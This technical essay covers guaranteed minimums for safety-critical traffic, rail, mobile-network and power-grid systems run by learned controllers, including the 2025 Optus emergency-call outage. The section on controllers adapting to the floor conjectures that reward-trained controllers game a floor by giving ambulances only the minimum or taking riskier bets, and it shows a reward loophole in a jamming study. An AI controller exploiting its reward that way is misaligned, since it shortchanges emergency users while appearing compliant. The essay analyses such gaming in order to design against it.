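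Four fixed rules restrict the posted speed limits. The first rules out any limit more than 10 mph above the one at the next gantry downstream, so that drivers slow down in steps. Training had already penalised larger drops, but violations could still occur, so Zhang and colleagues added the rule. The others keep posted limits close to the actual speed of traffic, enforce the local maximum, and lower any limit that is higher than those on both neighbouring signs.

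At gantries with the usual 70 mph maximum, about 98% of the controllers' decisions over the day passed the last three rules unchanged. This figure counts choices made after the first rule has removed some options as the controllers' own. In the eastbound peak hour, it fell to 86.5%. The rules changed decisions most often when traffic was heavy, which can't be seen from the daily average. When the gantries with lower local maximums are included, the daily figure falls to 81% westbound and 87% eastbound, because the controllers were trained as if all gantries were alike.

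Fixed rules can also interfere with each other. The local maximum applies after the step rule, so if roadworks cap one gantry at 50 mph, a permitted sequence of 70 and 60 becomes 70 and 50, which breaks the step rule. Such conflicts are a good reason to put a final check outside the program that makes the corrections. Here, the traffic centre's software checks the speeds again before it posts them.

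The learned system was 14% better at correctly warning drivers of slow traffic ahead than the rule-based program it replaced, and it responded to unexpected congestion with 75% less delay. The crash rate fell by 26%, but this preliminary figure is relative to a period without variable limits, so it is little help in judging whether the learned system was better than the rule-based program. All four rules concern safety, and none guarantees any driver a share of the road.

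Learned programs have also begun to control road signals. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its program manages signals for more than 55,000 drivers a day and has shortened average queues by over 5%. The program is a language model, and CISA and its partners advise against using language models for safety decisions in such systems. Fixed yellow times and a conflict monitor can take those decisions away from the model, but the junction would still need a service rule to limit how long the model can hold a side road at red.

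At a busy junction in San Anselmo, California, an AI controller simulates the traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best timing from a list of "allowable signal plans". Time spent at the junction fell by about 30%, according to US DOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026). The list is fixed, so the controller can choose only from actions judged acceptable in advance. The controller may not count as learned, however, because US DOT describes live simulation rather than a trained policy.

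The figures from Beijing are harder to interpret. *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, reports that average speed rose by 15.6% and average travel time on major roads fell by 32.5%. Over the same trips, that rise in speed would normally cut travel time by only about 13.5%, so the two figures probably cover different roads or hours. ITU also lists the response to exceptional conditions as a remaining weakness, and a fixed service rule would matter most in those conditions.

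Simulations allow more controlled comparisons, but the choice of baseline matters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) points out that researchers often compare learned signals with fixed timings, although most real signals are actuated, meaning they use detectors and simple rules to extend or end a green light. Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) used actuated control as the baseline in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, which simulated a corridor using traffic data from Coral Gables, Florida. Their learned program cut average delay by 4.9% to 19.9%, depending on the time of day.

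### Ambulances and buses at the signal

An emergency vehicle can interrupt the normal signal sequence, which engineers call preemption. Buses and trams usually get a milder form called priority, such as a few more seconds of green. Neither may shorten a yellow. Preemption may cut short the walk sign and the pedestrian clearance, so an approaching ambulance can leave someone halfway across the road with too little time to finish crossing. Priority must leave the clearance intact.

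If several vehicles request priority at a traffic signal at once, Wisconsin DOT recommends serving trains first, then boats, fire engines and ambulances, police cars, light rail and finally buses. This order reflects how important each vehicle is and how hard it is to stop.

Preemption also weakens the 140-second limit. If each interruption adds 30 seconds and the signal then resumes where it left off, three ambulances can raise the longest wait to 230 seconds. If the signal always restarts with phase A instead, an interruption every two minutes could keep D red indefinitely, because reaching D from the start of A can take 135 seconds. After an interruption, the signal should serve the phase with the least time left before its deadline. The operator should also make sure a learned controller cannot send preemption requests itself.

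Learned programs already request priority for buses at traffic signals. San José, California, began testing one on two bus routes in 2023 and later extended it across the city. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city says the pilot halved the time buses waited at red lights. The same service rule could protect drivers and pedestrians on side roads from a program that requests priority too often.

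### Queues that block the next junction

A signal can stay within all its limits and still let no cars through if the road ahead is full. Suppose two junctions are 150 metres apart on a single-lane road, with room for about 20 queued cars between them. The upstream signal is green for 40 seconds and lets 20 cars into that stretch. The downstream signal is green for its minimum of 10 seconds and lets five out.

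When the upstream signal next turns green, 15 cars are still on the road and most of the next 20 do not fit. If those drivers enter anyway, they stop inside the junction and block the cross street, whose cars cannot move even though their green comes on time. If four junctions around a city block fill up like this, each queue is blocked by the one ahead of it, and no choice of green signals can clear them.

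The minimum fails here because it guarantees seconds of green, while drivers need space on the road ahead. A fixed rule can limit the upstream signal to releasing only as many cars as will fit. With 15 cars on the road, it would cut the upstream green to 10 seconds. But if the road stays full, the upstream signal must either exceed the maximum wait or send cars into a blocked junction. The downstream signal therefore has to release at least as many cars each cycle as the upstream signal is required to send.

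A learned controller can reduce the problem by accounting for traffic further along the road. In a simulation of Toronto's Sheppard Avenue, a controller that took upstream congestion into account cut the total time vehicles spent in the network by up to 19% compared with the city's signal plan, according to US DOT's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026). This average improvement doesn't guarantee that a queue will never reach the previous junction.

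Queues are most dangerous where a road crosses a railway. An approaching train can trigger a special sequence at a nearby traffic signal. The signal first gives cars on the tracks a green light and time to leave, then stops other cars from turning towards the tracks. The green light is of little use if the road beyond is full, so some crossings also have a signal that stops cars before the tracks.

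### Trains that are safe but do not move

Railways enforce their safety rules separately from the decision about which train goes first. Equipment called an interlocking connects the signals with the points, the movable rails that direct a train. It clears a signal only when the points are locked in the correct position, the track ahead is free and no conflicting route is set. Train protection brakes a train automatically if it is about to go beyond the section it may use. If a learned dispatcher requested two conflicting routes, the interlocking would refuse one of them.

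The interlocking does not limit how long a train waits. Suppose a branch joins a busy main line, and a learned dispatcher earns more reward for fast passenger trains than for freight. It can set a safe route for one express after another and leave a freight train at a red signal on the branch all day.

Human dispatchers can cause the same kind of delay. US law gives Amtrak's passenger trains preference over freight trains, and in 2024 the Justice Department sued the freight railway Norfolk Southern for delaying one of Amtrak's services. An interlocking could not have enforced that preference, because holding a passenger train at a red signal is safe.

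A simple service rule would limit how many trains may go ahead of a waiting train. If the limit is four and each train occupies the junction for at most 3 minutes, a freight train waits at most 15 minutes, including 3 minutes for a train already in the junction when the freight train arrives. This assumes that no train breaks down and the line ahead has room.

On single-track lines, that last assumption can fail as it does on the full city block. For example, two passing loops, X and Y, might have two tracks each and a single track between them. If two eastbound trains fill X and two westbound trains fill Y, none of the four can go forward until one of them reverses to make room. The interlocking allowed each train into its loop because the track there was free at the time.

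A rule that keeps one of the four tracks empty prevents this, provided the lines beyond the loops are clear. A telephone link similarly keeps its last few circuits for direct calls. The rule must override the limit on waiting, because otherwise a train that has already let four others pass might take the last free track. On a longer line with many loops, finding every combination that leads to a standstill is much harder, so a cautious rule that sometimes holds a train unnecessarily may be easier to trust than an exact one.

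## Why a floor that is kept can still fail to protect

Some floors fail because of a software fault, as when the processor reservation in Linux left background work stuck for 42 seconds. But a floor can work as designed and still leave the users it is meant to protect without what they need.

### Counting blocks instead of data

The ambulances' 20 blocks carry less data when reception is poor, and the loss can be much greater than the halving considered earlier. A 20 MHz 4G carrier has 100 blocks, each 180 kHz wide, so 20 blocks cover 3.6 MHz. With good reception, a link might carry 4 bits per second per hertz, which would give the ambulances 14.4 Mbit/s. At the edge of the cell, it might carry only 0.5, which would give them 1.8 Mbit/s. If the ambulances need 6 Mbit/s, they would have more than twice that with good reception and less than a third of it at the cell edge, but the operator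 would record the floor as met in both cases.

The operator can set the floor as a data rate instead. To deliver a rate *R* at *e* bits per second per hertz, the station needs

*R* ÷ (180 kHz × *e*)

blocks. For 6 Mbit/s that is 9 blocks with good reception and 67 at the cell edge. This protects the ambulances better, but it can take two-thirds of the cell away from everyone else. At 0.3 bits per second per hertz, even all 100 blocks would not be enough.

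A reasonable compromise is to guarantee 6 Mbit/s but cap the guarantee at, say, 50 blocks. That is enough wherever reception supports at least 0.67 bits per second per hertz, so the operator can tell the ambulance service where in the cell the guarantee holds. Spain's daily minimum for voltage control had a similar weakness, because it was set as a number of power plants rather than as the megavars the grid needed.

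### A reserve that a learned program spends

A floor set in physical resource blocks (PRBs) is even less reliable when someone jams the signal by transmitting noise that makes part of the spectrum unusable. *Jamming-Resilient PRB Reservation for Latency-Critical O-RAN Network Slicing* (Delavari and Farooq, 2026) simulates this in an industrial 5G cell with eight broadband devices and eight that receive urgent messages. The cell has 218 PRBs for sending data to the devices, with a quota of 140 for broadband, 60 for urgent traffic, and the remaining 18 held in reserve.

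Even without jamming, the urgent quota may be too small. One PRB carries between 0.45 and 1.24 Mbit/s, depending on where the device is, so the quota of 60 PRBs carries between 27 and 74 Mbit/s. New data for the eight urgent devices arrives at 41.6 Mbit/s. If all eight were in the worst spots, the quota would carry only 65% of that data. By Delavari and Farooq's figures, 60 PRBs are certain to be enough for only five urgent devices, but they chose eight to put the cell under stress.

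A learned xApp decides every 10 ms how many reserved PRBs to give each slice. It can respond to an attack or use the reserve beforehand to clear waiting data. The jammer is on for 1.25 seconds at a time, with equal gaps between, and removes 5 to 20 PRBs while on. Delavari and Farooq trained the xApp on 2,000 simulated ten-second runs and tested it on 50 more against three simpler policies. "Idle" never uses the reserve, "Aggressive" adds about as many PRBs as the jammer removes, and "Random" picks any permitted action.

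Under Idle, the average delay of urgent messages during attacks rose sharply as the jammer removed more PRBs, because data piled up in the queues. The learned program kept the delay low in weak attacks, strong attacks and attacks that changed strength partway through. Aggressive used nearly the whole reserve in strong attacks and still protected urgent traffic less well there, since 18 PRBs can't replace 20. The learned program also used reserved PRBs most efficiently, measured as the inverse of the average delay divided by the number of PRBs used.

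These results favour the learned program, but a useful comparison is missing. No policy permanently adds the 18 PRBs to the urgent quota, which would give a fixed minimum of 78. Idle leaves them unused even when urgent messages are waiting, so some of the program's advantage over it probably comes from having more PRBs to use. The results are also averages, which can stay low even if a few messages arrive very late. The simulated jammer follows a schedule, whereas a real attacker could wait until the program had committed its reserve.

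The learned program also decides whether urgent traffic gets any of the 18 reserved PRBs, and it may give them all to broadband, so the reserve isn't a floor in the sense used here. An operator could instead split the reserve. For example, a fixed rule could hold 10 PRBs for urgent traffic and release them whenever an urgent message has waited more than 5 ms, while the learned program could allocate the other 8 freely.

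### Floors that no longer fit together

The two quotas in the jamming study add up to 200 PRBs, which is everything outside the reserve, so any attack leaves too few ordinary PRBs to meet both. At its strongest, the jammer leaves 180 of these, and Delavari and Farooq let the quotas shrink. If both shrank in proportion, urgent traffic would have 54 PRBs. If urgent traffic came first, it would keep its 60 and broadband would have 120.

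Any set of floors can add up to more than the available capacity when capacity falls. Suppose ambulances have a floor of 40, police 30 and a water company's sensors 20. These floors total 90, which fits within a capacity of 100 but exceeds a capacity of 70. The table shows four ways to divide the 70 when every class needs its full floor.

| Rule | Ambulances | Police | Water sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
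| Cut all floors in proportion | 31.1 | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Ambulances first, then police, then sensors | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Sensors first, then ambulances, then police | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Smaller floors of 25, 15 and 10 first, then ambulances, police, sensors | 40 | 20 | 10 |

Cutting the three services' floors proportionally breaks all three guarantees, though it looks fair. If each service needs its full floor to work at all, all three fail even though there is enough capacity to run two.

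With an order of precedence, class *i* receives

*xᵢ* = min(*dᵢ*, *Fᵢ*, *C* − *x*₁ − … − *xᵢ*₋₁)

where *dᵢ* is its demand, *Fᵢ* its floor, *C* the capacity, and the subtracted terms are what the classes ahead of it received. In the second row of the table, the ambulances have their guarantee as long as the capacity is at least 40, the police need at least 70 and the sensors at least 90. The operator should give each service its figure, because a floor of 20 that disappears below a capacity of 90 is much less useful to the water company than it sounds.

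The fourth row is a compromise for services that can do something useful with less. It first gives each class enough to stay in contact, which uses 50, then divides the remaining 20 by precedence.

Someone has to set the order of priority before a shortage, as Wisconsin's transport department has done for trains, boats and ambulances that request the same traffic signal. Otherwise the learned controller will set it, or it will depend on which request the equipment processes first.

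### False claims and real emergencies

A missing label can leave an important user outside the floor, as happened to the gas sites missing from the Texas lists of critical circuits. False labels also weaken the floor, by letting other users take the protected capacity. Suppose twenty ambulances send 300 kbit/s each and share a floor of 10 Mbit/s. If a faulty tablet in one of them starts streaming video at 8 Mbit/s under the ambulance label, the total rises to about 14 Mbit/s, which delays every ambulance's messages.

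With a limit of 500 kbit/s per ambulance, one faulty ambulance can add only 200 kbit/s to its usual traffic, which keeps the total to at most 6.2 Mbit/s. The limit does little against an attacker who can register hundreds of false ambulances, so the operator also has to control who joins the class, for instance by issuing the SIM cards itself.

A public emergency number can't work that way, because anyone must be able to call it. Australia's emergency number, 000 or Triple Zero, received 14.6 million calls in 2025, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026). Operators answered 11.7 million of them and passed just over 9 million to the police, fire and ambulance services. The unanswered calls included misdials and hang-ups. Nearly four calls in ten never reached an emergency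 service, although some of those callers may have had a real emergency.

The operators filter out false calls before they reach ambulance dispatchers, but those calls have already used the network's protected capacity. A floor sized for only the 9 million useful calls would have been too small, although misdials are usually shorter and use less capacity than useful calls.

This also makes it hard to test whether emergency calls work. When Australia's networks had to block phones that could not reach Triple Zero, they told the affected customers directly, partly to avoid many test calls to the operators. An independent review of the 2025 Optus outage nevertheless recommended that customers test their own phones. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) points out that, according to a footnote in the review, this conflicts with a rule to minimise non-genuine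 calls. It would be better for networks to make the test calls themselves, to a number answered by a machine.

A real emergency can overload the floor even if every label is correct, as in the earlier example of a major accident. The limit on each ambulance doesn't help, because no ambulance exceeds it. An automatic rule that treats a sudden surge as an attack would make things worse by refusing genuine users. Wan and colleagues' limit on filters applies here, because a genuine surge can look the same as an attack.

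The available remedy is to send locations and short texts before pictures and video within the protected class. An Australian Senate inquiry recommended a reliable way to text Triple Zero, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. Texts would also use much less capacity than voice calls in an overload.

### The Optus outage of September 2025

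A floor on one resource does not protect the other equipment that an emergency call needs. On 18 September 2025, most emergency calls on the Optus mobile network failed for about 14 hours in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. No learned controller was involved. A senior official told the Senate that a firewall upgrade caused the failure (Chisholm, in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*).

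The Optus board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, an infrastructure executive. The most detailed account of the review appears in trade-press articles republished by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association. Shortly after midnight, before the upgrade, engineers at Nokia, which ran network operations for Optus, locked a gateway without first diverting its traffic. An Optus engineer had asked for the equipment to be isolated as a precaution, although none of the six previous upgrades of this type had required isolation.

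Ordinary calls failed briefly and then moved to other gateways. Emergency calls did not move automatically, because the phone must register again for each one and determine whether to try another gateway, network or radio technology. Of 605 attempts, 84 connected by another path within Optus and 66 connected through a competitor's network. The other 455 appear not to have connected. Optus linked two deaths to the outage, and coroners were still investigating in September 2026, according to The Point.

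Nothing in these findings suggests a shortage of radio capacity. If Optus had reserved 55 PRBs in every cell for emergency calls, the calls would have had enough PRBs and still failed at the gateway. The special treatment of emergency calls may have made the fault harder to notice. Millions of calls a day would reveal a fault in the ordinary path, but few calls use the emergency path, so a fault there can go unnoticed for hours.

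The fallback also worked badly. When a phone's own network can't carry an emergency call, the phone is supposed to use any other network in range, which engineers call camping on. The review found that this often took 40 to 60 seconds, longer than callers who hear only silence are likely to wait, according to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*. Optus had also cut its emergency call timer from 600 seconds to 10 so that one model of phone would retry sooner after a failure, while other Australian networks used 150 to 600 seconds. The short setting appears to have made camping on less likely to succeed, and Optus has since restored 600 seconds.

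Staff at several companies could have caught the problem earlier. Alerts began within minutes, but Nokia's staff assumed that the planned work had caused them. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure in a few states. Five customers told Optus that they could not reach Triple Zero, but the company did not escalate their reports. Telstra, which answers emergency calls for the whole country, noticed nothing unusual. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra told the Senate inquiry that 66 extra calls from other networks over 14 hours were "not discernible". Optus tested the service only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m.

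The review lists ten mistakes and attributes them to a lack of care. Surfing Complexity, a blog on engineering failures, objects that the engineer who locked the gateway was following a procedure that three colleagues had checked, and that the review doesn't examine why their decisions made sense to them. The objection matters for anyone designing a floor because more careful staff might have prevented this outage, but emergency calls would still have lacked the automatic fallback that ordinary calls had.

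Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, sued Optus in July 2026. It alleges that on 1,005 occasions Optus breached two legal duties, to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it (ACMA 2026). The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, and the court has not yet ruled. The law already required Optus to carry these calls, but a legal requirement does not ensure that calls are rerouted when a gateway is locked.

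In July 2026, a different shared part failed at Telstra. A server that keeps time for the network counts weeks with a 10-bit number, which returns to zero after 1,024 weeks, or nearly 20 years. When the count reset, the server's clock went back to 2006, and mobile phones and payment terminals could not connect. The outage also disrupted trains. Information Age's *Telstra outage blamed on known bug in obsolete server* reports that Telstra checked on 639 people whose emergency calls had failed. A railway with a perfect service rule for its trains could still have depended on that clock.

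Suppose each of two gateways is out of service 1% of the time. If they fail independently and calls can use either one, both are out only 0.01% of the time. Now suppose both depend on a shared time server that is out 0.1% of the time. Calls then fail about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often, and adding a third gateway would barely help.

Many base stations can also depend on the same learned program. Farooq and Zhu (2026), in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, warn that a vulnerability in an xApp or rApp could spread faulty policies throughout the radio network. A floor in each base station would contain some of that damage, unless the same program can change all the floors.

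The best remedy is probably to test the whole path rather than the floor alone. If a machine in each state had made a test call every five minutes, Optus could have known about the failure before 12:30 a.m. The Senate inquiry also recommended mandatory roaming, which would let customers use another company's network when their own is unavailable. Labor senators opposed it, and Coalition senators wanted to wait for the competition regulator's inquiry. It is unclear how much roaming would have helped in September 2025, because the phones still had a working Optus signal and ordinary calls went through.

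### Controllers that adapt to the floor

A floor also changes the conditions under which a controller learns, so the controller may learn to treat the ambulances worse than before. This is a conjecture about operating networks, but it follows from how reward-based training works.

The controller might give only the minimum the floor requires, even when more is needed. Suppose the reward gives one point for each block of video and subtracts 50 points whenever the ambulances have fewer than 20 blocks and need more. If the ambulances need 30, the controller gives them 20, because it earns ten points by using the other ten for video and loses none for the ambulances' shortfall. A better reward would subtract more than one point for each block the ambulances need but don't get.

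In one test, Hussain and colleagues' learned program usually chose its smallest urgent budget. This shows that a controller can stay close to a minimum, but not that the minimum caused it to do so.

The controller might also take more risks because the floor limits the consequences. Economists call the same effect moral hazard when an insured person takes less care. Suppose the ambulances need 30 blocks in every slot, and the reward subtracts 10 points for each missing block. A cautious setting always gives them 30. A bolder setting reserves more capacity for video in advance, which earns an extra 15 points per slot on average but leaves nothing for the ambulances in one slot out of ten.

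Without a floor, the bolder setting incurs an average penalty of 0.1 × 30 × 10 = 30 points per slot, so the controller learns to be cautious and the ambulances never go short. With a floor of 20, the shortfall in a bad slot is only 10 blocks, and the average penalty drops to 10 points. If the bolder setting still earns 15 extra points, it now scores higher than the cautious one. The ambulances then lack one block per slot on average, compared with none before the operator installed the floor.

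The floor still limits the shortfall to 10 blocks in any slot, which improves the worst case, but the average shortfall has grown. The ambulances would also be at greater risk if the floor were switched off for maintenance, because the controller would already have learned to take more risks.

The reward in the jamming study might encourage a similar response. The learned program normally loses points for using reserved PRBs, but this penalty disappears when the delay of urgent traffic or the broadband speed misses its target by more than one unit. Let *w*ᵤ be the weight on urgent-traffic delay and *w*ᵣ the weight on the reserve. If the program is using the whole reserve and meeting both targets, it loses *w*ᵣ points. If the delay then rises to slightly more than one unit above its target, it loses *w*ᵤ × ln 2, or about 0.69*w*ᵤ, and nothing for the reserve. The program would score higher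 by missing the delay target in this way if *w*ᵣ were more than 0.69 times *w*ᵤ. Applying the reserve penalty at all times would remove this incentive.

For the base station, the operator can keep the allocator running during training but calculate the penalty from the controller's proposal before the floor corrects it. The controller then receives the full 30-point penalty for the bolder setting. To test whether the problem is real, researchers could train two copies of a controller in the same simulator, one with the floor and one without, and compare how much each proposes for the ambulances. If the copy trained with the floor regularly proposed less, that would be good evidence for the conjecture.

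### Harm outside the protected class

When capacity falls, a floor shifts the shortage to the users it doesn't cover. Suppose ambulances use 20 blocks and other users 80, and interference then cuts the station's capacity from 100 blocks to 60. If everyone took the same percentage cut, each group would lose 40%. With a floor of 20 blocks for ambulances, they lose nothing and the other users lose half.

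Most people would accept that trade, but some people outside the ambulances' slice may also have urgent needs, such as a community nurse with an ordinary phone or a patient waiting for her call. A learned controller rewarded for the total data it delivers could give all the remaining blocks to a few people with good reception, and the nurse would get nothing even though every floor was met.

A small minimum for every user would take little capacity. Giving 50 ordinary users 100 kbit/s each, enough for a voice call, takes 5 Mbit/s, or 10 blocks if a block carries 500 kbit/s. That leaves the controller 30 of the 60 blocks. Researchers who test a floor should also report what happens to the users it doesn't cover. Delavari and Farooq give results for urgent traffic but none for the eight broadband devices, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from giving those devices worse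 service.

Harm can also build up through decisions that are each acceptable. Suppose a grid is short of power for two hours every evening for 30 days, and a learned dispatcher has to disconnect one of ten ordinary feeders each time. It picks the one where an outage costs the company least. If that is always the same feeder, one neighbourhood loses 60 hours of power and the other nine lose none. A filter that checks each decision separately would approve all 30, because the dispatcher never disconnects the hospital's feeder.

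Requiring the dispatcher to take the feeders in turn would cut this to six hours for each neighbourhood. A more flexible rule could use a token bucket that counts hours of outage instead of bits. If each feeder has an allowance of 4 hours that refills by 1 hour a week, no feeder can lose more than about 8.3 hours in the month. Together, the ten allowances cover the 60 hours that the grid needs. A longer shortage would exhaust them, and the operator would again need an order of precedence.

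New promises can build up in the same way. Suppose the base station has 100 blocks and a floor of 20 for ambulances, and a learned program sells businesses a guaranteed 5 blocks each. If the only test for a new contract is that the floors total no more than 100, the program can sign up sixteen businesses. If interference then removes 30 blocks, only 70 are left to cover guarantees of 100. An operator can prevent this by testing each new contract against the reduced capacity of 70, which would stop the program after ten businesses.

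## Choosing the size of the floor when demand changes

So far the ambulances' floor of 20 blocks has been a given. An operator who has to choose that number must weigh the loss to other users when a reserved block stays empty against the much greater loss to patients when the ambulances need a block and don't get it.

### The best floor for a known demand

Let c_idle be the cost of one idle reserved block and c_short the cost of one missing block, and suppose that twice as many blocks cost twice as much. One more block in the floor sits idle whenever demand is at or below the old floor, and prevents a shortfall whenever demand is above it. If *p* is the probability that demand exceeds the floor, the extra block is worth reserving as long as *p* × c_short is larger than (1 − *p*) × c_idle. At the best floor the two are equal, so

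*p* = c_idle/(c_idle + c_short)

This is the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. *The Nonstationary Newsvendor with (and without) Predictions* (An, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a century old and applies it to staffing and cloud computing.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for an idle block and 50 for a missing block. Then *p* is 1/51, or about 2%. If the ambulances' demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 blocks and a standard deviation of 2, the floor has to be 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, or about 14.1 blocks.

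Suppose mean demand rises to 13 because the city buys more ambulances. The same floor is then only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and demand exceeds it about 29% of the time. The average number of missing blocks grows even faster, by a factor of 25. The total expected cost per slot rises from 4.9 to 19.4, and a new floor of 17.1 would bring it back to 4.9.

Setting the floor too high adds less to the cost than setting it too low. If the operator sets the floor at 17.1 while the mean stays at 10, the cost is 7.1. Three blocks too many add 2.3 to the cost, compared with 14.6 for three too few.

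The drift also matters more than the penalties. If the penalty for a missing block is 500 instead of 50, the best floor rises only to 15.8. Letting other users borrow idle blocks, so that the penalty for an idle block is 0.1 instead of 1, has the same effect.

### Four ways to set the number

An operator can keep the floor constant, change it on a timetable, calculate it from measured demand with a published formula, or let a learned program raise it above a constant minimum. The table shows how each method would perform under the drift from 10 to 13.

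| Design | Floor after the drift | What remains if the measurement or the learned program is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One constant | 14.1 until someone changes it | 14.1, because it uses neither |
| Timetable | 17.1 in the hours listed as busy, 14.1 otherwise | The listed value, if the clock is right |
| Published formula | Rises as new readings replace old ones | Nothing, unless the formula includes a minimum |
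| Learned reserve above a constant | Rises if the program predicts the change | 14.1 |

A timetable works well for demand that follows the calendar, such as busy Saturday nights. If a concert raises Tuesday's demand to Saturday's level, the chance of an ambulance shortfall returns to 29%. The timetable also needs a reliable clock. A fault like the one that set Telstra's time server back to 2006 could cause the system to use the wrong day's floor.

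A floor set by a formula adjusts to changes that nobody listed, but with some delay. Suppose the formula adds 4.1 blocks to the average demand of the past four weeks. Two weeks after mean demand suddenly rises to 13, the four-week average is 11.5 and the floor is 15.6, which demand exceeds about 9% of the time. The floor is right again after four weeks.

Grid operators use formulas of this kind. Under a Dutch rule in the official gazette, Staatscourant (2026), the operator compares the one-minute average of the grid's imbalance with the fifteen-minute average. It must hold enough fast reserve to cover all but the most extreme 0.5% of the differences in each direction, an amount that anyone with the data can check.

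The quality of the formula's result depends on the data series it uses. On 22 June 2026, ACER's *Decision No 08/2026* (2026) amended the EU energy regulators' agency's method for sizing reserves across regions. Four weeks later, ACER's *Corrigendum of 20 July 2026 to Annex I, Ia, II and IIa* (2026) replaced the series named in the first text, the control error, with the imbalance that the reserves have to deal with. The control error is only the imbalance left after reserves have acted.

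In the worst 1% of cases in 2018, Belgium was short by more than 402 MW before reserves acted and by more than 167 MW afterwards, according to its grid operator, Elia (2023). A reserve based on the second figure would be less than half as large as one based on the first.

The base station's operator can make the same mistake. If the controller never gives the ambulances more than their floor, and the operator resets the floor each month from the blocks they received, the records will never show a need for more than 14.1 blocks, even after the mean has reached 13. The formula has to use the amount of data waiting to be sent. An and colleagues likewise assume that the decision-maker sees all demand, including unmet demand.

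The learned design never lets the floor fall below a constant 14.1, even if the program wrongly expects a mean demand of 6. If the program expects a mean of 13, it can raise the floor to 17.1. The floor also needs an upper limit, because a wrong prediction of 60 would otherwise take more than half of the station from everyone else. The constant can also become outdated. If the mean has drifted to 13 and the program fails, the ambulances again face shortfalls 29% of the time.

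### Belgium's learned reserve

Belgium uses a version of this design on its national grid. Under the rules in Elia (2024), the operator calculates the next day's reserve every morning before 7 a.m. For each quarter of an hour it takes the largest of three values:

1. A learned estimate, based on past imbalances in similar weather, at similar demand and at a similar time of day, which should cover 99% of the risk.
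2. The largest loss that a single failure could cause.
3. The amount that would have covered 99% of all imbalances over the past two years.

If the learned estimate fails for technical reasons, Elia uses a simpler version. If that fails too, Elia uses a fixed distribution that it updates monthly. The learned estimate can therefore raise the reserve but never lower it below the other two values.

Elia notes that for power shortages, the learned estimate is typically lower than one of the other values, so it has no effect. It matters more for surpluses when the undersea cable from Britain is importing, because an importing cable cannot cause a surplus by failing and the second value is therefore small.

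That second value depends partly on machine learning, because Elia has to set the reserve before it knows which way the cable will run and uses a learned forecast to predict the direction. If the forecast is for import but the cable exports 800 MW, a cable failure would leave a surplus of 800 MW that the second value did not include. The third value still applies. In an eight-month test, the forecast was right in 92% of the cases where it gave a direction. When the predicted flow is below 50 MW, Elia treats the direction as uncertain and covers both directions.

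A separate learned program sets the fast, automatic part of the reserve, which used to be a constant 117 MW. Elia keeps the result between 64% and 144% of the program's own twelve-month average. If that average were 117 MW, the limits would be about 75 and 168 MW. If the program then set the reserve at 75 MW every day for a year, the average would fall to 75 MW and the lower limit to 48 MW. A persistent error could therefore gradually lower the limit meant to contain it.

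Two other rules reduce this danger. Elia raises the result by up to 20% for a month of poor grid balancing and by up to 20% for a poor year. Slower, manual reserve makes up the difference between the automatic part and the total, so the total doesn't shrink. A minimum set in megawatts would still be safer than one set as a percentage of the program's own average.

According to *Dynamic reserve* (2026), MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, now also sets reserve requirements with machine-learned forecasts of uncertainty.

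### What a worst-case guarantee costs

Computer scientists study the same choice under the name "algorithms with predictions". They ask how much an algorithm can gain from a good forecast while limiting the damage from a bad one. The standard example is ski rental, where renting skis costs 1 per day, buying them costs *b*, and the skier doesn't know how long the season will last. An operator faces a similar choice between paying for emergency capacity by the day and reserving it permanently.

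Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent until the next day's rent would bring the total to *b*, and then buy. With *b* = 10, the skier buys on day 10 and pays at most 9 + 10 = 19. Someone who knew the season's length would pay 10, so the ratio is 1.9, and it never exceeds 2 for any price. Trusting a forecast completely is riskier, because if the forecast is 3 days, the skier rents throughout and pays 100 instead of 10 when the season lasts 100 days.

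Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, use a parameter λ between 0 and 1 to set how far to trust the forecast. If the forecast is for at least *b* days, the skier buys on day λ*b*, and otherwise on day *b*/λ (both rounded up). The cost is at most 1 + λ times the best possible when the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times when it is wrong.

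With λ = 0.5 these ratios are 1.5 and 3. For *b* = 10, the skier buys on day 5 if the forecast is long and on day 20 if it is short:

| Forecast | Actual season | Skier pays | Best possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 30 days | 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Long | 5 days | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Short | 5 days | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Short | 30 days | 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

The forecast improves the ratio for a long season from 1.9 to 1.4 but worsens the worst case from 1.9 to 2.9. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) proves that no fixed rule offers a better trade-off.

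Kumar and colleagues also study a processor that runs jobs of unknown length, which is closer to a floor. Their scheduler gives a share λ of the processor to the jobs with the shortest predicted times and divides the rest equally among all unfinished jobs. With λ = 0.8, every job keeps its equal part of the remaining 20%, however bad the predictions are. The total of all waiting and running times is then at most 1.25 times the minimum possible if the predictions are perfect, and at most 10 times the minimum if they are bad. Dividing the whole processor equally keeps the total within 2 times the minimum in every case, so using predictions this way lowers the bound from 2 to 1.25 when they are perfect but raises the worst-case bound from 2 to 10.

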